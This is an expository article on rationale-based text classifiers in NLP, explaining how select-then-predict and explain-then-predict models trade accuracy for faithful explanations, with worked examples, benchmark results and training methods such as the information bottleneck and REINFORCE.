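# The accuracy cost of language models that must predict from their own rationales

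## Rationale models and what their accuracy cost means

Text classification assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Neural networks do this well, but a network that reads a whole review and outputs "positive" doesn't show its user which parts mattered. One response is to split the classifier into two parts. The first reads the text and produces a rationale that a person can read, either a few words highlighted in the text or a short written explanation. The second receives only the rationale and outputs the label.

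A classifier that sees only a fifth of a review tends to get more reviews wrong than the same kind of classifier reading the whole text. The gap between their scores is the accuracy cost, and its size depends on the texts, the training method and the underlying network. A gap of zero can mean that the rationale contained everything relevant, but it can also mean that the two parts of the model learned to bypass the restriction.

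### One review, two designs

An invented review reads, "The plot drags for an hour, but the two leads are superb and I left smiling." Its correct label is positive.

A select-then-predict model has a selector and a predictor. The selector reads all sixteen words and marks each one 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). Suppose it keeps "superb", "left" and "smiling". The predictor receives those three words, with blanks in place of the others, and outputs "positive". In symbols, the text is X = [x₁, …, xₗ], the selector computes a mask M of ones and zeros, and the rationale is Z = M ⊙ X, where ⊙ multiplies position by position. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) gave the design its standard form in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They required a rationale to be short and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the whole text. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) uses the same two parts and sets a length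 budget, a target for the share of the text that the selector keeps. Three words out of sixteen would just fit a budget of 20%.

An explain-then-predict model writes its rationale instead of highlighting parts of the input. Its first network might turn the review into "The reviewer found the film slow but loved the acting and went home happy", and its second network reads only that sentence and outputs "positive". In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built such a model for pairs of sentences and trained the two networks separately.

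The two designs serve much the same purpose for a film review, but some tasks need a written rationale. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) uses the question of what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, with "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" as the choices. No subset of the question's words connects friends with fun, but a written explanation can add that such a meal usually means a good time.

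### What the guarantee covers

Many explanation methods leave the classifier unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy. The model labels the review from its full text, and a separate procedure then searches for the words responsible. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, do this for an already trained classifier. Their method adjusts a mask over the input until the visible words alone still produce the label with high probability and the hidden words alone do not. Computing one explanation can take two to three minutes.

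It is hard to show that the highlighted words drove the prediction. Researchers commonly measure sufficiency, which is the drop in the label's probability when the model sees only the highlighted words (a small drop is good), and comprehensiveness, which is the drop when it sees the text without them (a large drop is good). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Explaining a prediction after the fact therefore keeps the model's full accuracy but leaves room for dispute about whether the explanation describes the model.

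The design of a rationale model settles part of that dispute. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) call a rationale faithful by construction if it was the only text the predictor was given. Nobody has to test whether the dropped words influenced the predictor, because it never received them.

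A plausible explanation convinces a human reader, whether or not the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about how the model made its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

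Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only which text the predictor received, not why the selector chose it or how the predictor got from it to the label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, illustrate this with an imaginary review of a film about the history of Iran, in which the reviewer is disappointed only that the film is so short. In their example, "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data than "disappointed" is, but the selector has learned to imitate human highlighters, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector can then respond to "Iran" but pass on "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" flips the label, yet the rationale, though faithful by construction, doesn't include "Iran". In the extreme case, called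 label leakage through selection, the selector determines the label itself and encodes it in its choice of words.

In that paper, Jacovi and Goldberg propose letting the predictor decide on the full text and only then looking for a highlight on which the same predictor gives the same answer. This avoids the loss of accuracy because the prediction uses the full text. But the highlight is then only supporting evidence for a decision that may also depend on other words, so the method loses the guarantee that distinguishes rationale models.

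### Networks and datasets

The underlying network, or backbone, comes in two main types in this literature. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time, using each word to update a list of numbers called its state, and bases its prediction on the state after the last word. Researchers usually trained these networks from scratch on labelled examples of the task. A transformer processes all the words together, and in each layer it updates every word's vector with information from the others. A pretrained transformer such as BERT first learns to fill in missing words in a very large body of general text, and researchers then adjust it to the task with a much smaller set of labelled examples.

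As Jain and colleagues point out, a word's vector inside a transformer or a bidirectional recurrent network may carry information from any other word in the text. If the selector passed the predictor its internal vectors for "left smiling", it could also pass along information from the rest of the review. So for the guarantee to hold, the predictor has to start again from the selected words themselves.

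A few datasets recur throughout. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected several of them into a benchmark with human-marked evidence. The lengths below are averages in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, holds single sentences from film reviews (17 tokens) with sentiment labels, in the simplest version just positive and negative.
- AG News holds short news items (30 tokens) on science, sport, business or world affairs.
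- Evidence Inference asks whether a clinical trial found that a treatment significantly increased, significantly decreased or did not significantly change an outcome; the full articles run to 4,761 tokens, and Jain and colleagues use only the abstracts, at 349.
- Movies holds 2,000 whole film reviews (774 tokens), positive or negative.
- MultiRC pairs a passage (303 tokens) with a question and a candidate answer, true or false, and the question depends on several sentences of the passage.
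- BeerAdvocate holds about 1.5 million beer reviews (145 words) with star ratings for look, smell, palate and taste, and the model predicts the rating.
- SNLI holds 570,000 pairs of sentences, and the task is to label whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither; e-SNLI adds a human-written explanation to each pair.

Movies is the easiest of the long-text tasks, so it is a weak test of how much accuracy rationale models lose. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) adds a harder task, classifying 954 invasion biology papers by which of ten hypotheses they address, partly because a difficult task can expose these losses.

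### Measuring the cost

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model labels correctly. It can be misleadingly high when one label dominates. If 90 of 100 reviews are positive, a classifier that always outputs "positive" has an accuracy of 90%. Macro F1 guards against this by averaging the F1 scores of all labels with equal weight. A label's F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of examples given the label for which it is correct, and recall is the share of examples with that correct label that the model labels correctly. The always-positive classifier has an F1 of about 0.95 on "positive" and 0 on "negative", so its macro F1 is about 0.47.

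The accuracy cost is the full-text model's score minus the rationale model's score on the same test set, in points. Jain and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.90 on SST for the full-text model and 0.81 for their best rationale model, a difference of 9 points. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, instead list the percentage increase in error. For the same method on SST they give 90%, because the shortfall from a perfect score rose from 10 points to 19. On AG News, a drop of 3 points, from 0.94 to 0.91, becomes a 50% increase. Both measures are legitimate, but a reader who mixes them will badly misjudge the comparison.

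The full-text model must have the same backbone as the rationale model. Suppose a recurrent full-text model scores 84, a BERT full-text model 90 and a BERT rationale model 87 (invented figures). The rationale model is 3 points worse than the BERT full-text model, but comparing it with the recurrent model would make it look 3 points better, entirely because of BERT. The same problem arises when comparing two rationale methods from different years, so Jain and colleagues rebuilt the earlier methods on BERT before comparing them with their own. The comparison between rationale and full-text models is still used outside the benchmarks. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) compares a classifier that reads only the extracted sentences with one that reads the original report.

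Small losses of accuracy are hard to measure on small test sets. The Movies test set in ERASER has 200 reviews, so one point of accuracy is two reviews, and at a true accuracy of 95% the standard error from sampling alone is about 1.5 points. Jain and colleagues found a one-point gap there, 0.95 against 0.94, but their full-text model ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 across training runs with different random seeds, so the gap is hard to distinguish from no loss.

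### Why a perfect reader cannot gain from a rationale

There is a simple reason to expect the cost to be zero or more. Let Y be the label. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) measures, in bits, how uncertain the label remains on average once one knows the text X. The selector computes Z from X, so

H(Y|Z) ≥ H(Y|X, Z) = H(Y|X).

The equality holds because Z adds no information once X is known. The inequality holds because extra information never raises uncertainty on average. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) describes the usual training goal for a selector, which is to maximise the mutual information I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). The same inequality caps this quantity at I(Y;X).

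The same rule holds for accuracy as for entropy. Running the selector before any predictor on Z gives a classifier on X with identical answers, so the best classifier on X is at least as accurate as the best one on Z.

The film review shows how the gap arises. Suppose two equally common sorts of review both call the leads superb. One sort ends "I left smiling", and 95% of these are positive. The other ends "I left early", and only 25% are positive. The best possible predictor with the full text labels the first sort positive and the second negative, and is right 85% of the time. If the selector keeps only "the two leads are superb" in both cases, the best a predictor can do is to say "positive" every time, which is right 60% of the time. The remaining uncertainty about the label rises from 0.55 bits to 0.97. If the selector had kept the endings instead, the predictor could still have reached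 85%.

The argument holds only if Z comes from the text alone, and human-written rationales often don't. The e-SNLI annotators saw the correct label before they wrote their explanations. In 2018 Camburu and colleagues trained a network to guess the label from the human explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time, against 84.01% for a network that read the two sentences. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the explanations contained information about the label that the annotators hadn't taken from the text. Scores on human explanations therefore don't show how accurate a working explain-then-predict model will be.

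Trained rationale models still sometimes beat their full-text baselines, because the theorem applies to the best possible predictor, which training does not produce in practice. With 1,600 training reviews of 774 tokens each, a network will find accidental patterns, such as an actor's surname that happens to occur mostly in bad reviews, and some of them will mislead it on the test set. A selector that removes irrelevant text can make the predictor's task easier. The baseline may also see only part of a long document, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. Jain and colleagues describe their full-text scores as an upper bound, and in their 2020 results no rationale model's average beats them, but those results cover only five datasets and may not hold on others.

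Extra text can also raise accuracy by giving a model unwanted shortcuts. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network that saw only the second sentence of each SNLI pair still got 67% of the labels right, because annotators had favoured certain words for certain labels. A rationale that leaves out these clues lowers accuracy on a test set with the same patterns, so part of the measured accuracy cost can come from losing the shortcut.

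### Three sources of loss

The inequality accounts only for accuracy lost by leaving evidence out. Better training of the predictor can't recover words that the selector dropped. How much this matters depends on how the evidence is spread through the text. Reviewers repeat their verdict in a long review, and when Jain and colleagues showed people random unbroken stretches of Movies reviews, 30% of each text, the people still labelled 84% of them correctly, compared with 99% when they saw the passages that human annotators had marked. In MultiRC, where the answer sits in particular sentences, people labelled 65% correctly from random stretches and 87% from the marked passages.

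Written explanations leave things out too. In the hamburger question, the predictor sees the explanation and the answer choices but not the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much that omission lowers accuracy on CoS-E, the commonsense question dataset that includes this example. The predictor scored 84.84% with human explanations, while a network that also received the question scored 90.42%. On e-SNLI, where annotators were told to write self-contained explanations, the difference was only about one point.

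Failed training is a separate problem, and it can lower accuracy much more than the loss of evidence does. The selector either keeps or drops each word, which makes it hard to train jointly with a predictor. Jain and colleagues reran an earlier method on AG News, keeping an unbroken 20% of each item, and it scored anywhere from 0.18 to 0.78 depending on the random seed. Their own method scored between 0.88 and 0.89 under the same constraints. A fifth of the words could therefore carry enough evidence for 0.88, and the earlier method fell short of that because of how it was trained. In explain-then-predict models, the corresponding problem is that the first network may write poor explanations. On CoS-E, the accuracy of Wiegreffe and colleagues' predictor fell from 84.84% on human explanations to 53.47% on generated ones, although part of that drop is because the human annotators had seen the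 answer.

The predictor may also read fragments badly. "Good" without the "not" before it suggests the opposite meaning, and Brinner and Zarrieß observe that even where there is no "not", a reader needs the neighbouring words to be sure of that. When Jain and colleagues showed people a random 30% of a Movies review as scattered single words instead of one continuous stretch, human accuracy fell from 84% to 65%. For networks, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that removing or masking the other words can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. This risk is greatest for a classifier trained only on whole texts. The predictor in a rationale model does train on fragments, but a pretrained backbone learned its language mostly from intact sentences. Jain and colleagues suspect that blanked-out words may disturb the training of transformers, particularly when researchers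 keep the lower layers fixed.

A published accuracy loss normally adds all of these together, but experiments can partly separate them. If the score varies widely between random seeds, the training is suspect. If a stronger predictor does better on the same rationales, the words held evidence that the original predictor failed to use. Any loss that remains after both checks probably comes from evidence the selector left out, and the remedy is then a longer rationale or a better choice of words.

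## Choosing the unit and length of the rationale

Builders of select-then-predict models have to decide whether the selector picks single words, unbroken spans or whole sentences, and how much of the text it may keep. Both choices affect how much evidence can reach the predictor and whether a person can understand the rationale.

### Words, spans and sentences

An invented passage has fifteen sentences of twelve words each. In the second sentence, Mara's ferry leaves Aberdeen at seven in the evening. The next eleven sentences describe the weather and the other passengers, and the reader learns in the fourteenth that the crossing took twelve hours. The question is when Mara landed, and the candidate answer, "seven in the morning", is correctly labelled true. A budget of 20% allows a rationale of 36 words, or three sentences.

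A word selector can keep just seven words, "ferry leaves seven evening" and "crossing twelve hours". A selector that must keep one unbroken span can't supply the evidence, because a span containing both facts runs through thirteen of the fifteen sentences. A sentence selector can, if it is allowed two sentences and finds the right ones. A human reader would prefer the two sentences, since the seven loose words leave some guessing about how they fit together.

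Datasets differ in how often an example needs more than one sentence of evidence. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) counted how many sentences each training example in ERASER needs, according to the human-marked evidence. Every MultiRC example needs at least two. In FEVER, where the model decides whether a Wikipedia passage supports or refutes a claim, 96,702 of 97,957 examples need only one.

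Whole sentences can still lose their meaning out of context. One question in MultiRC is what we are seeing when we see lightning, and the answer is the discharge of electrons. The passage mentions the discharge in one sentence, and the next sentence is "This is what we see as lightning." A rationale with only the second sentence would leave out what "This" refers to.

Selecting single words is more likely to drop a "not" than selecting longer spans. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a positive film review from which a selector kept "life-affirming" without the "not" before it. The predictor still output the correct label, but based on praise the reviewer had never given.

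A common compromise is to let the selector pick individual words but penalize it for scattering them. The penalty added to the training loss, Σ|mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁|, counts how often the mask switches between keeping and dropping words. It is 2 for the mask 0 1 1 1 0 0 and 5 for 0 1 0 1 0 1, so the selector tends to choose phrases, but it can still choose two from opposite ends of a text.

The ERASER experiments suggest that models lose less accuracy when they can select any words than when they must select sentences. DeYoung and colleagues compared Lei and colleagues' word selector, rebuilt on BERT, with a pipeline in which one BERT model picks a sentence and another classifies it. Both were trained on human highlights as well as labels. The word selector's macro F1 was 0.914 on Movies and 0.655 on MultiRC, against 0.860 and 0.633 for the pipeline. DeYoung and colleagues suspect that the word selector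 gained from being able to take any amount of text, so the comparison does not separate the effect of unit from that of length. Selecting words freely also gives a model more ways to signal the label through its choices, which could explain some of the advantage.

### How much to keep

One way to set the budget is to match the share of text that human annotators mark. In ERASER's training sets, annotators marked 1.3% of an Evidence Inference article, 9% of a Movies review, 17% of a MultiRC passage and 27% of an e-SNLI pair. These shares depend heavily on the instructions. Many annotators marked only enough evidence to support the label. When DeYoung and colleagues collected highlights of all the evidence in the Movies validation reviews, the share was 19.1%, compared with 7.5% under the original instructions.

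A single percentage also doesn't suit every text, since some reviews state their verdict in a phrase and others take paragraphs. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) instead computes a length for each text, with the usual fixed percentage as the maximum. The rationales were shorter than the maximum for most MultiRC and Evidence Inference texts, and in one MultiRC setting they were about 20 tokens shorter on average.

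Shorter rationales are not necessarily better for readers. Shen and colleagues trained a BERT-based model to select rationales of five lengths, from 10% to 50% of the text, and tested them on 100 reviews from the Movies dataset that the model had classified correctly. Crowd workers saw only the rationale, with dots in place of everything else, and guessed the sentiment. At 10%, they matched the model's label 61% of the time, slightly less often than with randomly chosen words of the same total length (63%). At 40%, they did clearly better with the selected words than with random ones, with an F1 of 0.80 against 0.70 on negative reviews and 0.81 against 0.71 on positive ones. Gains flattened at longer lengths. Earlier work on the same reviews had mostly kept 10 to 30% of the text. The study covers one dataset and one selector, and it didn't test rationales for wrong predictions.

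### Writing the budget into the training objective

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, set a length budget for a selector of whole sentences. The information bottleneck is a general principle for compression: find a reduced version Z of the input X that carries as little information as possible about X and as much as possible about the label Y. In symbols, one minimises I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth. Neither quantity is easy to compute for text, so Paranjape and colleagues derive a loss that a network can minimise in its place:

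L = E[−log q(y | m ⊙ x)] + β Σⱼ KL(p(mⱼ | x) ‖ r(mⱼ)).

Here m is the selector's mask, with one entry mⱼ per sentence, and the term with q is the ordinary classification loss. The selector gives each sentence a probability of being kept, and the program samples a mask from those probabilities. The classification loss is low if the predictor gives the correct label a high probability from the sentences that remain.

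The KL term compares the selector's probability θ for each sentence with a fixed probability π, the sparsity prior, which is the budget. For one sentence it equals θ log(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − π)). With π = 0.2 and natural logarithms, this penalty is 0 at θ = 0.2, 1.15 at θ = 0.9 and 0.15 at θ = 0.02. It is therefore zero overall when every sentence has a 20% chance of selection whatever its content, and it grows as θ moves away from 0.2 in either direction. Training moves θ away from 0.2 only where doing so lowers the classification loss by more than the penalty. In this version β multiplies the penalty, so a larger β means more compression.

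Earlier methods applied a fixed penalty for each sentence kept, which pushes the length down without limit. Paranjape and colleagues compared their bottleneck objective with an improved penalty that stops once the rationale is within the target length. The improved penalty still kept far too few sentences, with 11% on MultiRC against a target of 25%, and 4% on BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles) against a target of 20%. The bottleneck objective kept 26% and 22%.

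The prior also has to stay fixed and well below 1. A mask that keeps everything is independent of the text too, so at π = 1 it would incur no penalty. When Paranjape and colleagues let the older method learn how much text to keep, it kept 98 to 99% of the sentences, so it scored about as well as a full-text model but produced no real rationale.

At test time the selector keeps the highest-scoring sentences up to the budget. All the models use BERT. The scores in the table are weighted F1 multiplied by 100, averaged over five random seeds. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of each label in proportion to the label's frequency.

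| Dataset | Budget | Full text | Selected sentences | Selected sentences, with 25% human labels | Human highlights as the only input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 76.6 |
| Movies | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 71.7 |

Without human labels, the loss in accuracy ranges from 0.4 points on BoolQ to 7.0 on Movies. When Paranjape and colleagues let the selector keep more text on FEVER, accuracy rose, but agreement with human highlights fell because people had marked only short passages. They chose the text budgets in the table for agreement with the highlights, so a designer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen larger ones.

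To use human labels, which highlight sentences in a quarter of the training examples, Paranjape and colleagues replaced the KL term with one that rewards the selector for giving the highlighted sentences a high probability. The gap to the full-text score fell to 0.7 points on FEVER and 0.4 on MultiRC, and further labels reduced it little more. The budget was the same as before, so most of the original loss on these two datasets came from picking the wrong sentences. The labels helped much less on the other datasets. The gap was still 5.6 points on Movies and 5.4 on Evidence Inference, and the labels lowered the score on BoolQ. Paranjape and colleagues count BoolQ among the datasets where their model matches the full-text score, which is generous for a gap of 2.2 points.

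They also tried selecting words, with a recurrent layer on top of BERT, and reached 93.5 on Movies and 65.6 on MultiRC. Both scores are well above the sentence version's, in line with ERASER, but this version also used a different network.

Shen and colleagues later reported that their word selector scored almost as well as a model given the full text: 0.90 against 0.91 on Movies, 0.67 for both on MultiRC, and 0.90 against 0.89 on FEVER. These figures are optimistic because each comes from whichever of five budgets scored best on the test set. On BoolQ the selector scored 0.56, 9 points above the full-text model, but this gain probably reflects a weak baseline, since the full-text model scored only 0.47, far below the 65.6 in the table.

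### One sentence, without rationale labels

Glockner and colleagues tested a much tighter limit, a single sentence, and used no human highlights in training. Their network pairs each sentence of the passage with the claim (in FEVER) or with the question and candidate answer (in MultiRC), and adds one pair with no sentence. BERT then predicts a label for each pair separately, so the network never reads the whole passage at once.

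Each pair gets a confidence, which is the highest raw score that BERT gives to any label for it. A softmax function turns the confidences into weights w that add up to one, and training minimises Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the classification loss on pair i. The network can lower this sum by giving little weight to sentences from which it predicts the wrong label. Because the weights add up to one, it can't reduce them all at once, so it learns to be more confident about sentences that lead to the correct label. At test time the most confident pair supplies both the label and the rationale. No part of the network processes the full passage, so it can't infer the label from the passage and encode it in the choice of sentence.

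On FEVER, the method had a macro F1 of 90.1, compared with 90.2 for a BERT model given the full input. A FEVER passage has about twelve sentences, so Paranjape and colleagues' selector could keep two or three, yet it still lost 4.8 points. Since one sentence was nearly always enough evidence, this larger loss must come mostly from how the selector learned to choose sentences.

On MultiRC, the single-sentence model scored 65.2 and full BERT scored 67.3, a difference smaller than the variation between random seeds. This is odd, because no MultiRC question has all its evidence in one sentence. Glockner and colleagues sorted the test questions by how many of three single-sentence models had answered them correctly. Full BERT had a macro F1 of 93.3 on the 2,314 questions that all three got right and 11.8 on the 641 that none did. They also built a simple classifier that used only the number of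 words one sentence shared with the question and with the answer, and it reached 58.1 on the whole test set. Full BERT seems to depend on much the same surface clues as the single-sentence models. The small drop in score is therefore weak evidence that one sentence is enough, because full BERT wasn't combining sentences well either.

On Movies, the method scored only 53.3, against 90.1. Reviewers mix praise and complaint, and one negative review has four consecutive sentences praising the actors and characters before the reviewer concludes that the film fails. Training on single sentences forces the network either to label such praise negative or to become less confident about praise in general. It recognised 93% of the negative reviews in the development set but only 32% of the positive ones. Adding human highlights to training raised the test score to 85.6, so a single sentence is often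 enough to tell whether a review is positive if the network learns which sentence to look for.

### Human highlights as a yardstick

Training on human highlights of the evidence for a label gave mixed results in ERASER. DeYoung and colleagues trained the design of Lei and colleagues on all seven datasets twice, once with labels only and once with human highlights as an extra signal for the selector. The highlights never changed the score by more than 1.4 points, and on Movies they lowered it slightly, from 0.920 to 0.914. They often made the model's rationales agree much more closely with people's, for example raising rationale F1 from 0.379 to 0.692 on e-SNLI. On MultiRC, the selector trained without highlights kept none of the human evidence, but the model still scored 0.648, compared with 0.655 when trained with highlights.

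A full-text model with the same BERT-based network scored 0.970 on Movies, 0.960 on e-SNLI, 0.655 on MultiRC and 0.487 on CoS-E. The version with highlights scored 5.6, 4.3, 0 and 1.0 points lower, respectively. DeYoung and colleagues lacked the computing power to run their BERT version of the design on the three other datasets, so they used older word vectors there. The 15-point gap on FEVER (0.719 against 0.870) is therefore mostly uninformative.

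Human highlights do far better when models are both trained and tested on them alone. In the last column of the table above, they beat the full text on every dataset, by up to 20 points. These scores are not a realistic target for a selector, because highlights, like the e-SNLI explanations, can give away a label that the annotator already knew. The full-text models were also at a disadvantage on the long documents of BoolQ and Evidence Inference, because they read only an excerpt chosen by a word-matching program. In Evidence Inference, only 51.8% of the excerpts contained any of the marked evidence.

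The same highlights can be poor inputs for a model trained on full texts. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) trained four kinds of classifier on six datasets and measured the sufficiency of the human highlights for each. The most accurate was RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer similar to BERT. On five of the six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simple word-based classifiers.

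Some highlights omit necessary information. In one FEVER example, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the release date but not the title, so the highlight did not show which album the date belonged to, and the model's confidence almost disappeared. Annotation instructions can cause the same problem. Annotators of e-SNLI could highlight words only in the second sentence of a pair when the label was "neutral", so the highlight contains nothing to compare that sentence with. Sometimes there is nothing to mark, as when a Wikipedia comment counts as "no attack" because it contains no insult.

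At other times the highlight is adequate and the model is at fault. Carton and colleagues cite a pair of sentences in which a man "sits" on a couch and is "laying" on it. An annotator highlighted those two words as the contradiction, but the model had not learned that they conflict. A highlight can also look sufficient when it isn't, because the model's default answer happens to be correct. Their attack detector outputs "no attack" for an empty text, so an empty highlight looks almost perfectly sufficient. They correct for this by measuring how much the highlight improves on the empty text. Suppose a model gives a label a probability of 0.95 from the full text, 0.85 from the highlight and 0.75 from the empty text. The highlight has recovered only half of what the full text added, even though its probability is just 0.10 below the full text's.

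*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) tested whether sufficiency is related to accuracy, using six datasets and four small pretrained models. It measured sufficiency for each test example as the drop in the probability of the correct label when the model sees only the human highlight instead of the full text. Where the two were related, larger drops mostly went with correct predictions, the opposite of what one would expect, since a small drop indicates a good highlight. On the task where training with highlights had helped most, BERT trained this way was 62 percentage points more accurate on the tenth of examples with the largest drops than on the tenth with the smallest. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and only 1 for ModernBERT.

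Much of this follows from the definition. If the probability of the correct label falls by more than 0.5 without the context, it was above 0.5 with the context, so the full-text prediction was right. If it rises by more than 0.5, it was below 0.5 with the context, so in a two-label task the full-text prediction was wrong. The study found these thresholds for BERT in argument recognition, a two-label task. Shanklin and colleagues describe the original form of sufficiency, which avoids this effect by using the label the model predicted. Both forms depend on how the full-text model behaves, and neither measures the accuracy of a predictor trained on rationales.

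The study also compared two ways of combining highlights from several annotators, on a dataset of hateful and offensive posts. For all four models, the drop was smaller when the rationale included every word that any annotator had marked than when it included only the words that all of them had marked. The words that only some annotators marked evidently helped the models predict, so a length budget based on the words everyone agrees on is likely to be too short.

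## Training the selector and predictor together

Most datasets have labels but no human highlights, so the selector has to learn which words to keep from how well the predictor does with them. Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which computes how a slight change to each number inside the network would affect the loss, so that the numbers can be adjusted to reduce it. This doesn't work for the mask, because its entries can only be 0 or 1 and so can't change slightly. Researchers have several ways around this problem, which differ in how much accuracy the finished model loses.

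### The joint objective

In the model of Lei and colleagues, the selector outputs a probability pₜ for each word t. A program then draws a mask m at random, keeping word t with probability pₜ, and the predictor f rates the beer from the words that remain. Ratings run from 0 to 1, as a share of five stars. For a review x with correct rating y, the cost of a mask is

cost(m) = ‖f(m ⊙ x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ mₜ + λ₂ Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|.

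The squared error measures how far the predicted rating is from the correct one. Every kept word adds λ₁, and every switch between keeping and dropping adds λ₂. Training adjusts the selector and predictor together to minimise the expected cost, summed over the training reviews:

min Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E[cost(m)], with m drawn from the selector's distribution p(m|x).

In the simpler version of the selector, the choices are independent of each other given the review. In the other version, a small recurrent network takes earlier choices into account, so the selector can build phrases.

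Lei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004, with λ₂ twice as large. At λ₁ = 0.0003, a 20-word rationale adds 0.006 to the loss, which is large compared with the 0.0087 squared error of their best full-text model. The balance between the error and the penalties determines the rationale's length indirectly, so a small change in λ₁ can change the length a lot.

### The score-function gradient

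An exact calculation of the expected cost would run the predictor on every possible mask. A three-word text has 8 masks, but an average beer review of 145 words has more than 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient from a few sampled masks. Write φ for the selector's parameters. Once a mask is fixed, its cost no longer depends on φ, so only the probability of the mask needs differentiating:

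∇E[cost(m)] = Σₘ cost(m) ∇p(m|x).

Since the derivative of log p is ∇p / p, one can replace ∇p with p ∇log p:

∇E[cost(m)] = Σₘ p(m|x) cost(m) ∇log p(m|x) = E[cost(m) ∇log p(m|x)].

The right-hand side is an average over masks, so the program can estimate it by drawing a few masks, computing cost(m) ∇log p(m|x) for each, and taking the mean. This score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. The predictor's gradient is simpler because ordinary backpropagation works for a fixed mask.

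An invented example shows why the selector's gradient estimate is noisy. Suppose the text is "a superb film", the label is positive, and the selector starts with a probability of 0.5 of keeping each word. The prediction error is 0.1 if the rationale includes "superb" and 0.9 if it doesn't. With λ₂ set to zero, the total loss is the prediction error plus 0.1 for each kept word. The selector computes each probability from a log-odds score, log(pₜ/(1 − pₜ)), and the derivative of log p(m|x) with respect to that score is mₜ − pₜ. Each word's estimate is therefore the total loss times +0.5 if the mask keeps the word and −0.5 if it drops it. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive estimate makes the selector less likely to keep the word.

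| Mask | Words kept | Cost | Estimate for "a" | Estimate for "superb" | Estimate for "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 | superb | 0.2 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 0 1 | a, film | 1.1 | +0.55 | −0.55 | +0.55 |
| 1 1 0 | a, superb | 0.3 | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Mean of these three | | | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Exact value, all eight masks | | | +0.025 | −0.175 | +0.025 |

The mask 0 1 0 is the best of all eight, yet an update from that sample alone would make "superb" less likely to be selected and the other two words more likely. The training loss is positive for every mask, so each update makes the sampled mask less probable. A good mask becomes more probable only because updates from bad masks lower their probabilities more. This happens reliably over many samples but not over one or three. The mean of the three samples has the right sign for every word, but the estimate for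 "a" is eight times too large.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, a typical cost (here the average of 0.65), before multiplying. All three masks then push "superb" in the right direction, with estimates of −0.225, −0.225 and −0.175. The estimate for "film" still averages +0.21, far from the exact +0.025. Each mask has a single cost that applies to all its words, so only more samples can separate their contributions. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance of this estimator grows in proportion to the number of dimensions sampled, so the estimates are much noisier for a 145-word review than for a three-word one.

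### Results of the 2016 model

The best-known result of Lei and colleagues is how well the selector's rationales matched human labels. In about a thousand BeerAdvocate reviews, people had labeled which aspect of the beer each sentence describes. For appearance, 96.3% of the words the selector kept were in sentences about appearance. The figure was 80.6% for the highest-weighted words of a neural attention model, which gives every word a weight, and 38.3% for a bigram SVM, a linear classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words. All three kept 13 or 14% of the text. For palate, the figures were 80.2% for the selector, 65.3% for attention and 24.9% for the SVM.

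These figures measure the precision of the rationales, not task accuracy. A selector that always kept "the colour was" would have perfect precision on appearance, but the predictor couldn't guess the rating from those words. The test is also fairly easy because reviewers often cover an aspect in a single sentence, as Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*.

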